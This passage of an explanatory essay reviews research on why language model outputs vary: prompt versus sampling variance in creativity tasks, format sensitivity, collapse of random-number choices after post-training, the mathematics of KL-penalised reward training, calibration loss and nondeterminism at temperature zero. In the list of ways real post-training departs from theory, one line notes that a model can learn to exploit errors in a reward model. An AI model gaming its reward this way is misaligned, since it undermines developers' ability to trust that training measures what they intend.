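Comparing the effect of the prompt with that of the random draw requires repeating each prompt many times. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) did this in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, using a standard creativity task, thinking of uses for a plastic bottle. In December 2025, they collected 100 responses to each of ten prompts from each of 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. An automated system rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and a response's score was the average of its ideas' ratings. The researchers also counted the ideas.

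They then fitted a statistical model in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the language model, an effect of the prompt, an interaction between the two, and a remainder specific to that response. The interaction covers cases in which a prompt suits some language models better than others. For example, Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality on a prompt beginning "You are the most creative person on the planet", but as low as 11th on other prompts.

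| Share of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% (the remainder) |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Someone who uses a single model needs a different split, and the law of total variance provides it:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | prompt)] + Var(E[Y | prompt])

The first term is the variance among repeated responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is the variance of the prompts' average scores. Fixing the model removes the differences between models, which leaves 36.43 + 12.07 + 10.56 = 59.06 points of the originality figures. Sampling accounts for 10.56/59.06, or about 18%, and prompts account for the other 82%. The prompts' share includes the interaction because, within one model, the interaction is a difference between prompts. For the number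 of ideas, sampling accounts for about 69% and prompts for 31%.

These are averages over very different models. Haase and colleagues publish the mean and standard deviation for every combination of model and prompt, so sampling's share of the variance can be calculated for each model. Sampling accounts for about 10% of the variance in originality for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 61% for Mistral Nemo, a small model with 12 billion parameters.

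The shares also depend heavily on which prompts are in the set. Five of the ten use new strategies: they give an example, suggest fields to draw on, warn against generic ideas, ask for step-by-step thinking or assign the creative persona. Only four are minor variations on the baseline. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the published figures give:

| Prompts compared | Variance between prompts | Average variance within a prompt | Sampling's share |
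|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.065 | 0.007 | 10% |
| Baseline and the four minor variations | 0.007 | 0.005 | 38% |
| Baseline and the version with typing errors | almost 0 | 0.004 | nearly all |

Even some of the minor variations change the request. The one labelled as a change of phrasing asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", and raised average originality in all 12 models. A reordered version that stresses inventive and surprising purposes raised it in 11. But filling the baseline with typing errors changed no model's average by more than 0.05 points. Haase and colleagues describe the minor variations as on a par with the baseline, which fits the typing errors better than the new phrasing. Most of the 82% therefore seems to come from prompts that asked for something different, and an ideal predictor would respond to that difference too.

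Repeating the prompts was essential because two responses to the same prompt typically differ by about 0.1 points, more than the typing errors changed any model's average. With only one response per prompt, chance differences could easily have looked like an effect of spelling.

The originality score doesn't capture much of the variation between responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed about 45 ideas in response to the baseline prompt, and averaging over that many makes the scores differ less. Two responses could have no ideas in common and still get the same score. The 10.56% share is for average originality, and the texts themselves may vary far more.

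Across all models, prompts explain only a small share of the variance in the number of ideas, but this is also a little misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 15 ideas with the persona and 76 when told to think step by step, and prompts account for about 69% of the variance in its counts. The pooled share is low partly because GPT-5.1's counts vary so much on the same prompt. It averaged 216 ideas on the baseline prompt with a standard deviation of 132, and contributes more than half of all the sampling variance in the study.

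Haase and colleagues used one task and one object, and left each provider's default settings in place. The "model" share therefore includes differences in temperature and hidden instructions, and the "sampling" share may include changes on the provider's servers. They chose an open-ended task because its outputs vary widely, so the shares could be quite different for arithmetic or code.

### Changing only the format

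A stricter test keeps every word and changes only the layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing capitals, separators, spacing and the numbering of options. For example, "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE" followed by a dash. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they tested ten randomly chosen formats with the same instructions and worked examples.

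The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The effect persisted in larger models, with more examples, and after instruction tuning (post-training on instructions and responses). In a separate test, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The often-quoted 76-point gap is an extreme case from models that are now three years old. The gap between the best and worst formats also grows with the number of formats tried. If the accuracies of ten formats are roughly normally distributed and span 7.5 points, two formats picked at random differ by less than 3 points on average.

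Scoring can also magnify small changes in probability. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model ranked it above the other valid options, so a drop in the correct option's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 could turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a format made "yes" slightly more probable on every question, all the close calls would shift toward "yes", and accuracy could change a lot while the probabilities barely changed.

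Sclar and colleagues found that the best format for one model was often not the best for another, and that performance across formats correlated only weakly between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points, switching to a different format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. If formats mattered because they carried real information about what comes next, models that approximate similar text well should have performed best with similar formats. The weak correlation therefore suggests approximation error, although differences in training could explain some of it.

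Language models are still sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of this sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity varies widely among 50 open models, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the least sensitive and Mistral-7B-v0.3 the most. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invent creatures for another planet and are scored on how unusual the creatures are. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases, the largest change from the original score of any model tested.

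People may disagree about whether two paraphrases ask for the same thing, a problem that changes of format mostly avoid. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low agreement between the verdicts models gave on the same material when the prompt was paraphrased in four ways. Human annotators rated how far the prompts required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for real differences in meaning. The paraphrases in *AlienBench* avoid "extraterrestrial" and "animal" because either word would change what the prompt asks for.

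### Tests with right answers and questions about values

If every task a prompt might plausibly set leads to the same answer, changing the weights p(t | prompt) does not change the output. Wording should therefore matter less for questions with one well-known answer than for questions of opinion. Two recent measurements are consistent with this.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Across four prompt wordings, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so models wrote longer answers, many of which were cut off before they reached a conclusion. Counting these unfinished answers as wrong would have raised the share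 of variance explained by wording to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the required form of the answer. The models had responded reasonably to a different request, but the scoring would have recorded this as a large loss of accuracy, which is a reason for caution about large sensitivity figures in general.

Messing also analysed a safety benchmark in which language models judge whether other models' responses are safe. Wording on its own explained less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, while the choice of judge explained 43.8%. The interaction between wording and judge explained another 12.4%. Wording changed individual judges' ratings, but no wording made all the judges stricter, much as different formats worked best for different models in Sclar and colleagues' study. These shares can't be compared with those of Haase and colleagues, because they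 concern an average over many items, which removes nearly all the sampling noise.

Testing more items does not remove the effect of having used only one prompt. Suppose that scores on single items have a standard deviation of 40 points, and that the choice of wording shifts the average by a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 items, the usual 95% confidence interval, which ignores wording, contains the average over all wordings 92% of the time. With 2,000 items it does so only 58% of the time, because the interval has narrowed around the result for one wording. Messing found the same pattern when language models judged comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses. The interval's coverage fell to 78% with 2,000 comparisons.

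Models' answers to questions about values are less stable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, using 30 system prompts (instructions that come before the question) that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. Researchers use answers to these questions to place countries, and more recently models, on a two-dimensional map. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on this map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

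For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the standard deviations across random seeds and across prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases, so a single answer is often weak evidence of how a model differs from the others.

The count of 49 is probably too high. The variances of independent sources of noise add, so two standard deviations of 0.6 combine to about 0.85, not 1.2. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately used the simple sum as an upper limit. They also treated sampling unevenly. The open models answered the reworded prompts at temperature zero, but GPT-4o used its default temperature, so its "prompt" variation includes some random sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no measured sampling variation because its settings were fixed.

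An ideal predictor would also produce some of this shift. A combative opening is evidence about the person answering, and people who write combatively may hold different opinions from people who write warmly. A change in the model's view of abortion would be harder to justify if the prompt had only switched from calling it "an average person" to calling it "a typical individual". A single standard deviation over all 30 prompts mixes the two kinds of change.

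### Task signals inside the model

Yang and colleagues looked inside models for something that corresponds to the task. They studied 13 models and 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, and reported most results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared prompts that describe the task in words with prompts that give only examples. On the same set of antonym questions, Llama-3.1-8B was up to four times as accurate with some prompts as with others.

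Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each of which carries out attention in its own way. Yang and colleagues converted each head's output into token scores, as if it were the model's final output, and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. For some heads, which they call lexical task heads, these tokens described the task. One head gave "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries and capitals ending in "Japan:". On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a given task were the same for both styles of prompt. Other heads, called retrieval heads, gave the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

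Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the lexical task heads, and those heads produced stronger outputs. Adding examples to a prompt also tended to strengthen these outputs. For 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy.

Those are correlations, and an easy question might produce both a strong signal and a right answer. To test causation, Yang and colleagues used activation patching, which means recording the output of a component on one prompt and inserting it while the model processes another:

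1. They recorded the outputs of the lexical task heads on many prompts for one task and averaged them, so that the average carried information about the task but not a particular answer.
2. They inserted the average, multiplied by a scaling factor, while the model processed a prompt that gave no task, such as "Japan:" alone.
3. They measured how often the model now gave the capital.

Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the recordings came from instructions or from examples. Recordings from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though the two tasks share some heads. Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of normal performance, depending on the task.

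Yang and colleagues also patched prompts that the model had answered wrongly. A stronger task signal corrected some of the answers, and the retrieval heads gave the correct answer a higher score. In those cases the model had the knowledge it needed, but the original wording had not brought it out. This evidence would be weaker without the failed control with related tasks, because when every answer starts out wrong, any disturbance can only help.

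The ambiguous missile example weakened the signal for naming producers and strengthened the one for naming countries. This is close to what the mixture formula implies if the strength of the heads' output is treated as p(t | prompt). Yang and colleagues likewise suggest that the heads may be one way a transformer accumulates evidence about a task. But the strength of a head's output is not a probability, and nobody has shown that it changes by the amount Bayes' rule requires. The range from 10% to 90% also means that other parts of the network carry much of the task information. And because Yang and colleagues found the heads by matching their tokens to lists of descriptive words, the method could miss tasks that have no simple name.

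Measurements like these could still help to separate the two kinds of sensitivity. For an ideal predictor, the prompt "The antonym of push is" makes the task almost certain. If a model's task signal is weak there and strengthening it corrects the answer, the error comes from poor approximation. The prompt "Hwasong-6: North Korea" is ambiguous even for an ideal predictor, so a weaker signal for the producer task is correct.

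## Choosing a random number before and after post-training

A request for a random number between 1 and 30 is unambiguous, but it has 30 equally good answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) used this request to compare base models with their post-trained versions, and calculated the probability of every answer instead of sampling answers and counting them.

Estimating a model's distribution by counting its answers is imprecise at the usual sample sizes. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) describes 75,600 calls to six models, but only 100 for each combination of model, language, range and temperature. In 100 draws from a uniform source over 1 to 30, some numbers would come up seven times and others not at all. The total variation distance between those frequencies and the uniform distribution would average about 0.22. Several base models are much closer to uniform than that, so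 100 draws would not be enough to distinguish them from a uniform source.

### Adding up the spellings of a number

Ansari used models with downloadable parameters, which make it possible to read off the probability of any token after any text. For each integer n from 1 to N, the calculation is

P(n) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, s)

where s runs over spellings of n in tokens. Ansari counted two spellings, the number on its own and the number with a space before it. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for these, and a model may strongly prefer one of them, so leaving out either could give a plausible but wrong distribution.

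The last factor is the probability that the model ends its answer after the number. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and starts with "1" half the time. After the "1", it stops 10% of the time and writes "7" 60% of the time, and it always stops after the "7". Without the stop factor, the answer 1 would get a probability of 0.5, most of which belongs to longer numbers. With it, 1 gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 17 gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

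Dividing each P(n) by the sum over all n gives the distribution over valid answers. The calculation omits unusual spellings and treats a line break as the end of the answer, but it has no sampling error. In a check on one model, about 14% of 5,000 sampled replies were valid. The most probable number made up 58.7% of the valid replies, close to its calculated share of 57.9%.

### Fifteen pairs of models

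Ansari had usable results for 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. At N = 30, where the largest possible distance from uniform is 0.967, the tuned model was further from uniform in every pair.

| Model | Distance from uniform, base | Distance, tuned | Top number, base | Top number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
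| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. That probability comes from the model's own distribution at temperature 1, so it isn't an effect of the sampling software.

Post-training changed the most likely number in 12 of the 15 pairs. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, including a drop from 17.8% to 0.04% in Qwen3-1.7B. Ansari concludes that post-training makes a model concentrate its probability on one number, but that this number varies by model and can't be predicted from the base model.

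The tuned models did avoid some of the same numbers. They almost never chose the endpoints, 1 and N, which base models gave about 0.3 to 0.6 times the probability of an average number in between. At N = 100, the median tuned model also gave almost no probability to multiples of 10 other than 100. Base models did not avoid round numbers, and the median base model gave these multiples 0.92 times the probability they would have under a uniform distribution.

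Some of this avoidance occurs because a model that puts most of its probability on one number has little left for the others. The median tuned model's distance from uniform was 0.842 at N = 100. If all the excess were on a single number, each of the others would have about 0.15 of its uniform share. Tuned models gave the other multiples of 5, such as 35, 0.16 of their uniform share, so concentration alone could explain that figure, but not the near-zero figures for endpoints and multiples of 10.

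The main weakness of the comparison is that the two kinds of model received different prompts. The prompt for base models included two worked examples, one requesting a number from 1 to 7, with the answer 4, and one requesting a number from 1 to 12, with the answer 9. The prompt for tuned models put the request in their chat format and began the reply with "Answer: ". Both prompts required a number next, but changes of format can affect a model's output a good deal, and some of the gap may come from the examples.

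Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the parameters. They subtracted a base model's parameters from its tuned version's and added increasing amounts of the difference to the base model. They then asked for draws from five simple distributions, such as a fair coin or a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and measured the average distance from the target. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. For OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding distances were 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410. These tasks differ from Ansari's, but the result is good evidence that tuning itself causes much of the concentration.

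Additional training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens, without instruction tuning. Its distance from the targets was 0.168, slightly less than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version's distance was 0.540.

### What the prediction account implies for a base model

People do not choose numbers evenly. Kubovy and Psotka, psychologists whose work Ansari summarises, asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. A good predictor should choose 7 about that often if requests for a random number in the training text are mostly followed by people's choices, but should choose almost uniformly if they are mostly followed by tables of random numbers or program output. Without counts of what follows such requests,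 supporters of the prediction account could claim either result as a success.

The base models were somewhere in between. A distribution over ten numbers that gives 28.4% to one of them is at least 0.184 from uniform. For numbers from 1 to 10, Ansari's base models had a median distance of 0.190, and 7 ranked first in 11 of 16 cases. The similarity is suggestive at best, because the ranges differ and other numbers may account for part of the distance. OLMo's training text is public, so someone could count the answers in it and predict the model's distribution before measuring it.

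The tuned models are easier to assess. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a uniform random number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of 200 calls. A model that reproduced people's choices would answer 7 less than a third of the time. Tuned models may have learned which number sounds random to people, but they choose it much more often than people do.

*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) is the closest thing to a corpus test. It asked several assistants for sequences of 20 coin flips. Like people, the models switched between heads and tails too often and produced too few long runs, and these biases were usually stronger than in people. The paper also searched large text collections for similar sequences. It found no sequence of ten or more flips in half a million web documents or half a million Wikipedia documents, and 13 in a statistics forum.

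In strings of H and T from six corpora, another H followed an H between 62% and 81% of the time, but the models did the opposite. This is evidence against the explanation that the models reproduce how often each letter follows the previous one in a corpus. It is weaker evidence against the ideal-predictor claim, because nearly all the strings came from code, and a good predictor would distinguish variable names from coin flips. The models were also assistants, so the result does not show what their base versions would have done.

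West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base versions of Llama-3.1 with versions tuned in four ways, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model generated 1,500 single numbers from 0 to 10. The base models already chose 7 most often, but only by a little, and the tuned versions diverged from a uniform distribution by roughly ten times as much or more. Among the tuned versions, the one with only supervised fine-tuning diverged least.

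West and Potts also asked the models for ten numbers at a time. Ten random numbers from 0 to 10 contain no repeats only about once in 650 attempts, but every tuned model most often produced sequences with no repeats. Base models most often produced three repeats, which is also the most common number in true random sequences. The tuned models' output fits people's mistaken belief that random sequences should not repeat.

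Predictable models are easier to beat in games. West and Potts had each model play rock-paper-scissors against a program that calculated the model's most likely next move and countered it. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model won 17% and lost 67%.

### Distributions that a model can describe but not sample

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction affected the answer only by determining which option it always chose. The model gave 0.7 and 0.3 when asked for the distribution itself.

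That description proves little on its own, because the prompt contained the probabilities and the model only had to repeat them. A test with opinion surveys is more informative. For each of 100 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, the researchers asked GPT-4o to answer as 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distance between the combined answers and the real distribution averaged 0.46. When the researchers instead asked the model once for the whole distribution, the average distance was 0.22.

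In a separate check on 20 of the questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the person-question pairs. Real people who share six characteristics often disagree, so an ideal predictor of survey responses would vary its answers. The model had better information about that variation than its individual answers showed.

A higher temperature could not fix this. For some tasks, the top answer's score was at least 14 nats above the next answer's. Turning a 14-nat gap into 7-to-3 odds would take a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 16.5, but OpenAI's service allowed at most 2.

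Jang and colleagues measured the problem after each stage of OLMo-2's post-training. The average distance from the target rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Mistral-7B also got much worse, from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developer describes its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

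Rewards therefore can't be the only cause. Supervised fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, and if its example conversations usually give one confident, typical answer to each kind of request, a model that predicts them well will give less varied answers. Ansari considered a similar explanation, that the tuning data reflects human habits of choosing numbers, but reports being unable to test it because none of the models has public post-training data. Jang and colleagues describe the full OLMo-2 pipeline as released, so it may be possible to test the explanation on that model.

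#### Training a model to draw from a stated distribution

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to fix the problem with further training. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which gave heads a probability of 67.8% when the prompt described a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time.

The difficulty is that no single draw is right or wrong. A group of draws can match the target well or badly, but the usual training method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If every answer in a group receives the same score, the subtraction leaves zero and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues instead score each answer by

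2 × (target probability of the answer − share of the other answers that match it).

Suppose the target is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and a group of 64 answers contains 60 As and 4 Bs. Each A has 59 matches among the other 63 answers and scores 2 × (0.7 − 0.937) = −0.47. Each B has 3 matches and scores 2 × (0.3 − 0.048) = +0.50. Training then makes B more likely. The method needs some variety to start with, because 64 As would all have equal scores and the subtraction would again leave nothing.

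The table shows results on 100 targets from five families of distributions that were absent from training. The error is the median distance from the target beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. The table also gives scores on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
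| Prompting the model to write out probabilities | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target, chosen with hindsight | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Scoring each answer against the group | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The method removed about a third of the error. It did better on tasks close to its training data. When Arabi and colleagues trained on survey questions and draws from an urn with stated probabilities, it removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds, but MMLU scores fell by about two points.

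Their results also qualify the claim that models can describe distributions they cannot sample from. The small model correctly identified the type of distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time for five of six families, but the probabilities it wrote out for individual outcomes were as wrong as its draws. GPT-4o's ability to describe distributions accurately may not extend to much smaller models.

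### The distribution that reward training aims at

As noted earlier, developers often combine a reward with a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what this combination aims at. Let π₀(x) be the starting model's probability for output x, r(x) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for a distribution π that maximises

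J(π) = Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β Σₓ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)].

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. A short proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, finds the maximum without calculus. Define

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log[π\*(x)/π₀(x)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(x) cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

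J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best distribution. Korbak and colleagues interpret π\* as the result of applying Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

Suppose the starting model is uniform over 30 numbers and the reward for one of them is 5β higher than for the others. Since e⁵ is about 148.4, that number's probability becomes 148.4/(148.4 + 29), or about 84%, and each of the others has a probability of about 0.6%.

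| Bonus for one number | Its probability | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1β | 9% | 4% |
| 2β | 20% | 6% |
| 3β | 41% | 18% |
| 5β | 84% | 70% |
| 8β | 99% | 98% |

Raising the probability of 17 from 3.1% to 99.96%, as in gemma-3-4b, would take a reward bonus of about 11β over the other numbers. Whether this is plausible depends on β. If β were 0.01 and rewards ran from 0 to 1, the bonus would be only 0.11, and a reward model could easily have a quirk of that size.

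The formula also implies that rewards need not reduce variety at all. For any two outputs a and b,

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β].

If every valid number earns the same reward, their relative probabilities don't change. The distribution over valid numbers can narrow only if some earn more reward than others or if training departs from the formula.

Two papers draw seemingly opposite conclusions from this mathematics. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of probability on a few outputs, because every output that starts with some probability keeps some at the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated under the weak penalties and equal rewards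 common in practice. Both can be right, though the second point matters more to someone using the model. In the example, all 30 numbers keep a positive probability, but one of them gets 84%.

#### A preference for typical text

Raters who tend to prefer familiar wording would produce a reward difference of the right kind. Suppose that, among answers of equal quality, the reward includes a bonus of α log π₀(x), so that text the starting model finds more probable scores higher. The optimum is then proportional to

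π₀(x) × exp[α log π₀(x)/β] = π₀(x)^(1 + α/β).

This has the same effect on whole answers as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, every probability is squared, and an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. A slight preference can therefore have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

This is a plausible cause of repetitive stories and jokes, where some answers start out more typical than others. It explains the random numbers less well. Raising probabilities to a power keeps them in the same order, so each base model's top number should have stayed on top. In 12 of Ansari's 15 pairs, it did not. The different prompts could explain some of these changes when the base model was nearly uniform. They explain Qwen3-1.7B less convincingly, because its top number lost almost all its probability.

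### Where real post-training departs from the formula

Several steps in practice do not match the derivation:

- Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. In OLMo-2, the answers had become less varied before reward training began, so π₀ in the formula is the fine-tuned model and no longer the base model.
- Training stops before it reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often made little difference compared with stopping once the model had moved a certain distance.
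- The reward is usually another model's estimate of what people prefer. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model can learn to exploit its errors.
- Some training uses a very small penalty or none. Then nothing protects the original proportions, and all the probability can end up on the highest-scoring outputs.
- A network may be unable to represent π\*. The derivation allows any distribution, but training can only choose among those that some setting of the parameters produces.

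*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how the last point can reduce variety. Suppose valid answers earn 1 and invalid ones 0. As β shrinks, the formula's target approaches the starting model with all invalid answers removed and the valid ones in their original proportions. A network may be unable to exclude every invalid answer while keeping all the valid ones, but it can easily repeat a few answers that are certain to be valid, so training tends towards those. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a measured effect.

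*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, without a penalty, the optimum puts all probability on a single correct output. The stated objective doesn't require this. If 17 and 23 earn the same reward, always choosing 17 has the same expected reward as choosing each half the time. Korbak and colleagues claim only that the probability goes to the best outputs, which holds even when outputs tie. In a tie, the final probabilities depend on how training proceeds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards a small set of outcomes even when others are about as good, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it.

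### Confidence and correct answers

Rewarding correct answers can also damage calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose that a model cannot tell apart a large group of questions with two options, and that the more plausible-looking option is correct in 70% of them. Pre-training on similar text would lead it to give that option 0.7 and the other 0.3. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the two options earn 0.7 and 0.3 on average. With β = 0.1, the formula changes the odds from 7:3 to

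(7/3) × exp(0.4/0.1) ≈ 127 to 1,

so the model gives the plausible option a probability of about 99%. Its accuracy rises from 58%, when it sampled from 0.7 and 0.3, to about 70%. It is now right more often, but its probabilities are far too high.

OpenAI reported a loss of this kind in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report. The base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, and the post-trained model was noticeably less so. GPT-4 is an old model, but the arithmetic applies to any reward that depends only on being correct. Such a reward also weakens the earlier checks that look for disagreement between samples, because ten samples in this example would nearly always agree, even on the 30% of questions where the answer is wrong.

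However, a fall in variety can be harmless. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, using three methods that account for 50%, 30% and 20% of its correct solutions. If training raises its success rate to 100% and leaves those proportions unchanged, its outputs vary less only because the wrong answers are gone. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of variety among correct solutions by measuring the entropy of methods among valid, correct solutions only. The exponential of that entropy gives an effective number of methods.

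For three methods used in proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%, the effective number of methods is 2.8, both before and after the wrong answers disappear. If training instead left the proportions at 96%, 3% and 1%, it would be 1.2. Measuring the entropy of all outputs could fail to distinguish these cases. The difference matters for models trained on mathematics and code, where post-training should remove much of the variation but a user may still want several approaches to a hard problem.

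### Similarity between different models

If two models each chose uniformly from the same 30 numbers, their choices would match 3% of the time. If post-training made each model pick one favourite number 84% of the time, their choices would match 70% of the time if they had the same favourite, but only 1% of the time if they had different ones. Less variety within each model can therefore make the models' choices match either more or less often.

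Ansari's results include both situations. When tuned models picked a number from 1 to 10, 7 was the most probable choice in 28 of 33 tests. For 1 to 30, the number that most often ranked first was 17, in only 14 of 33 tests, and for 1 to 100 it was 42, in 13 of 33. Most models appear twice in these counts, with and without the prefilled "Answer: ", so the tests are not all independent.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different language models produce strikingly similar open-ended writing and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, different models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters.

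In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of the original paper's central results. They labelled each response by what it compared time to and tried several ways of grouping the responses, but none of this supported the description of two clusters. They also objected that the original paper compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and a recipe, whoever wrote them. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but much of the reported effect came from answering the same question. Changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity, contrary to the original conclusion that developers would have to change the training.

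Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to settle whether the hivemind is real. Comparing assistants with base models would help identify the cause, because base models should already show any similarity that comes from shared training text, but not similarity that comes from post-training. West and Potts found some evidence of a change during post-training in a small contest between poems by different versions of Llama-3.1. Human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the tuned models' poems more pleasant.

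## The same prompt at temperature zero

At temperature zero a model takes the most probable token at every step, so a repeated prompt should produce the same text every time, but on most servers it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes the best-known demonstration. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

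All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Those 8 can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split many more times later.

### Rounding and other people's requests

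Computers store most non-integers as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

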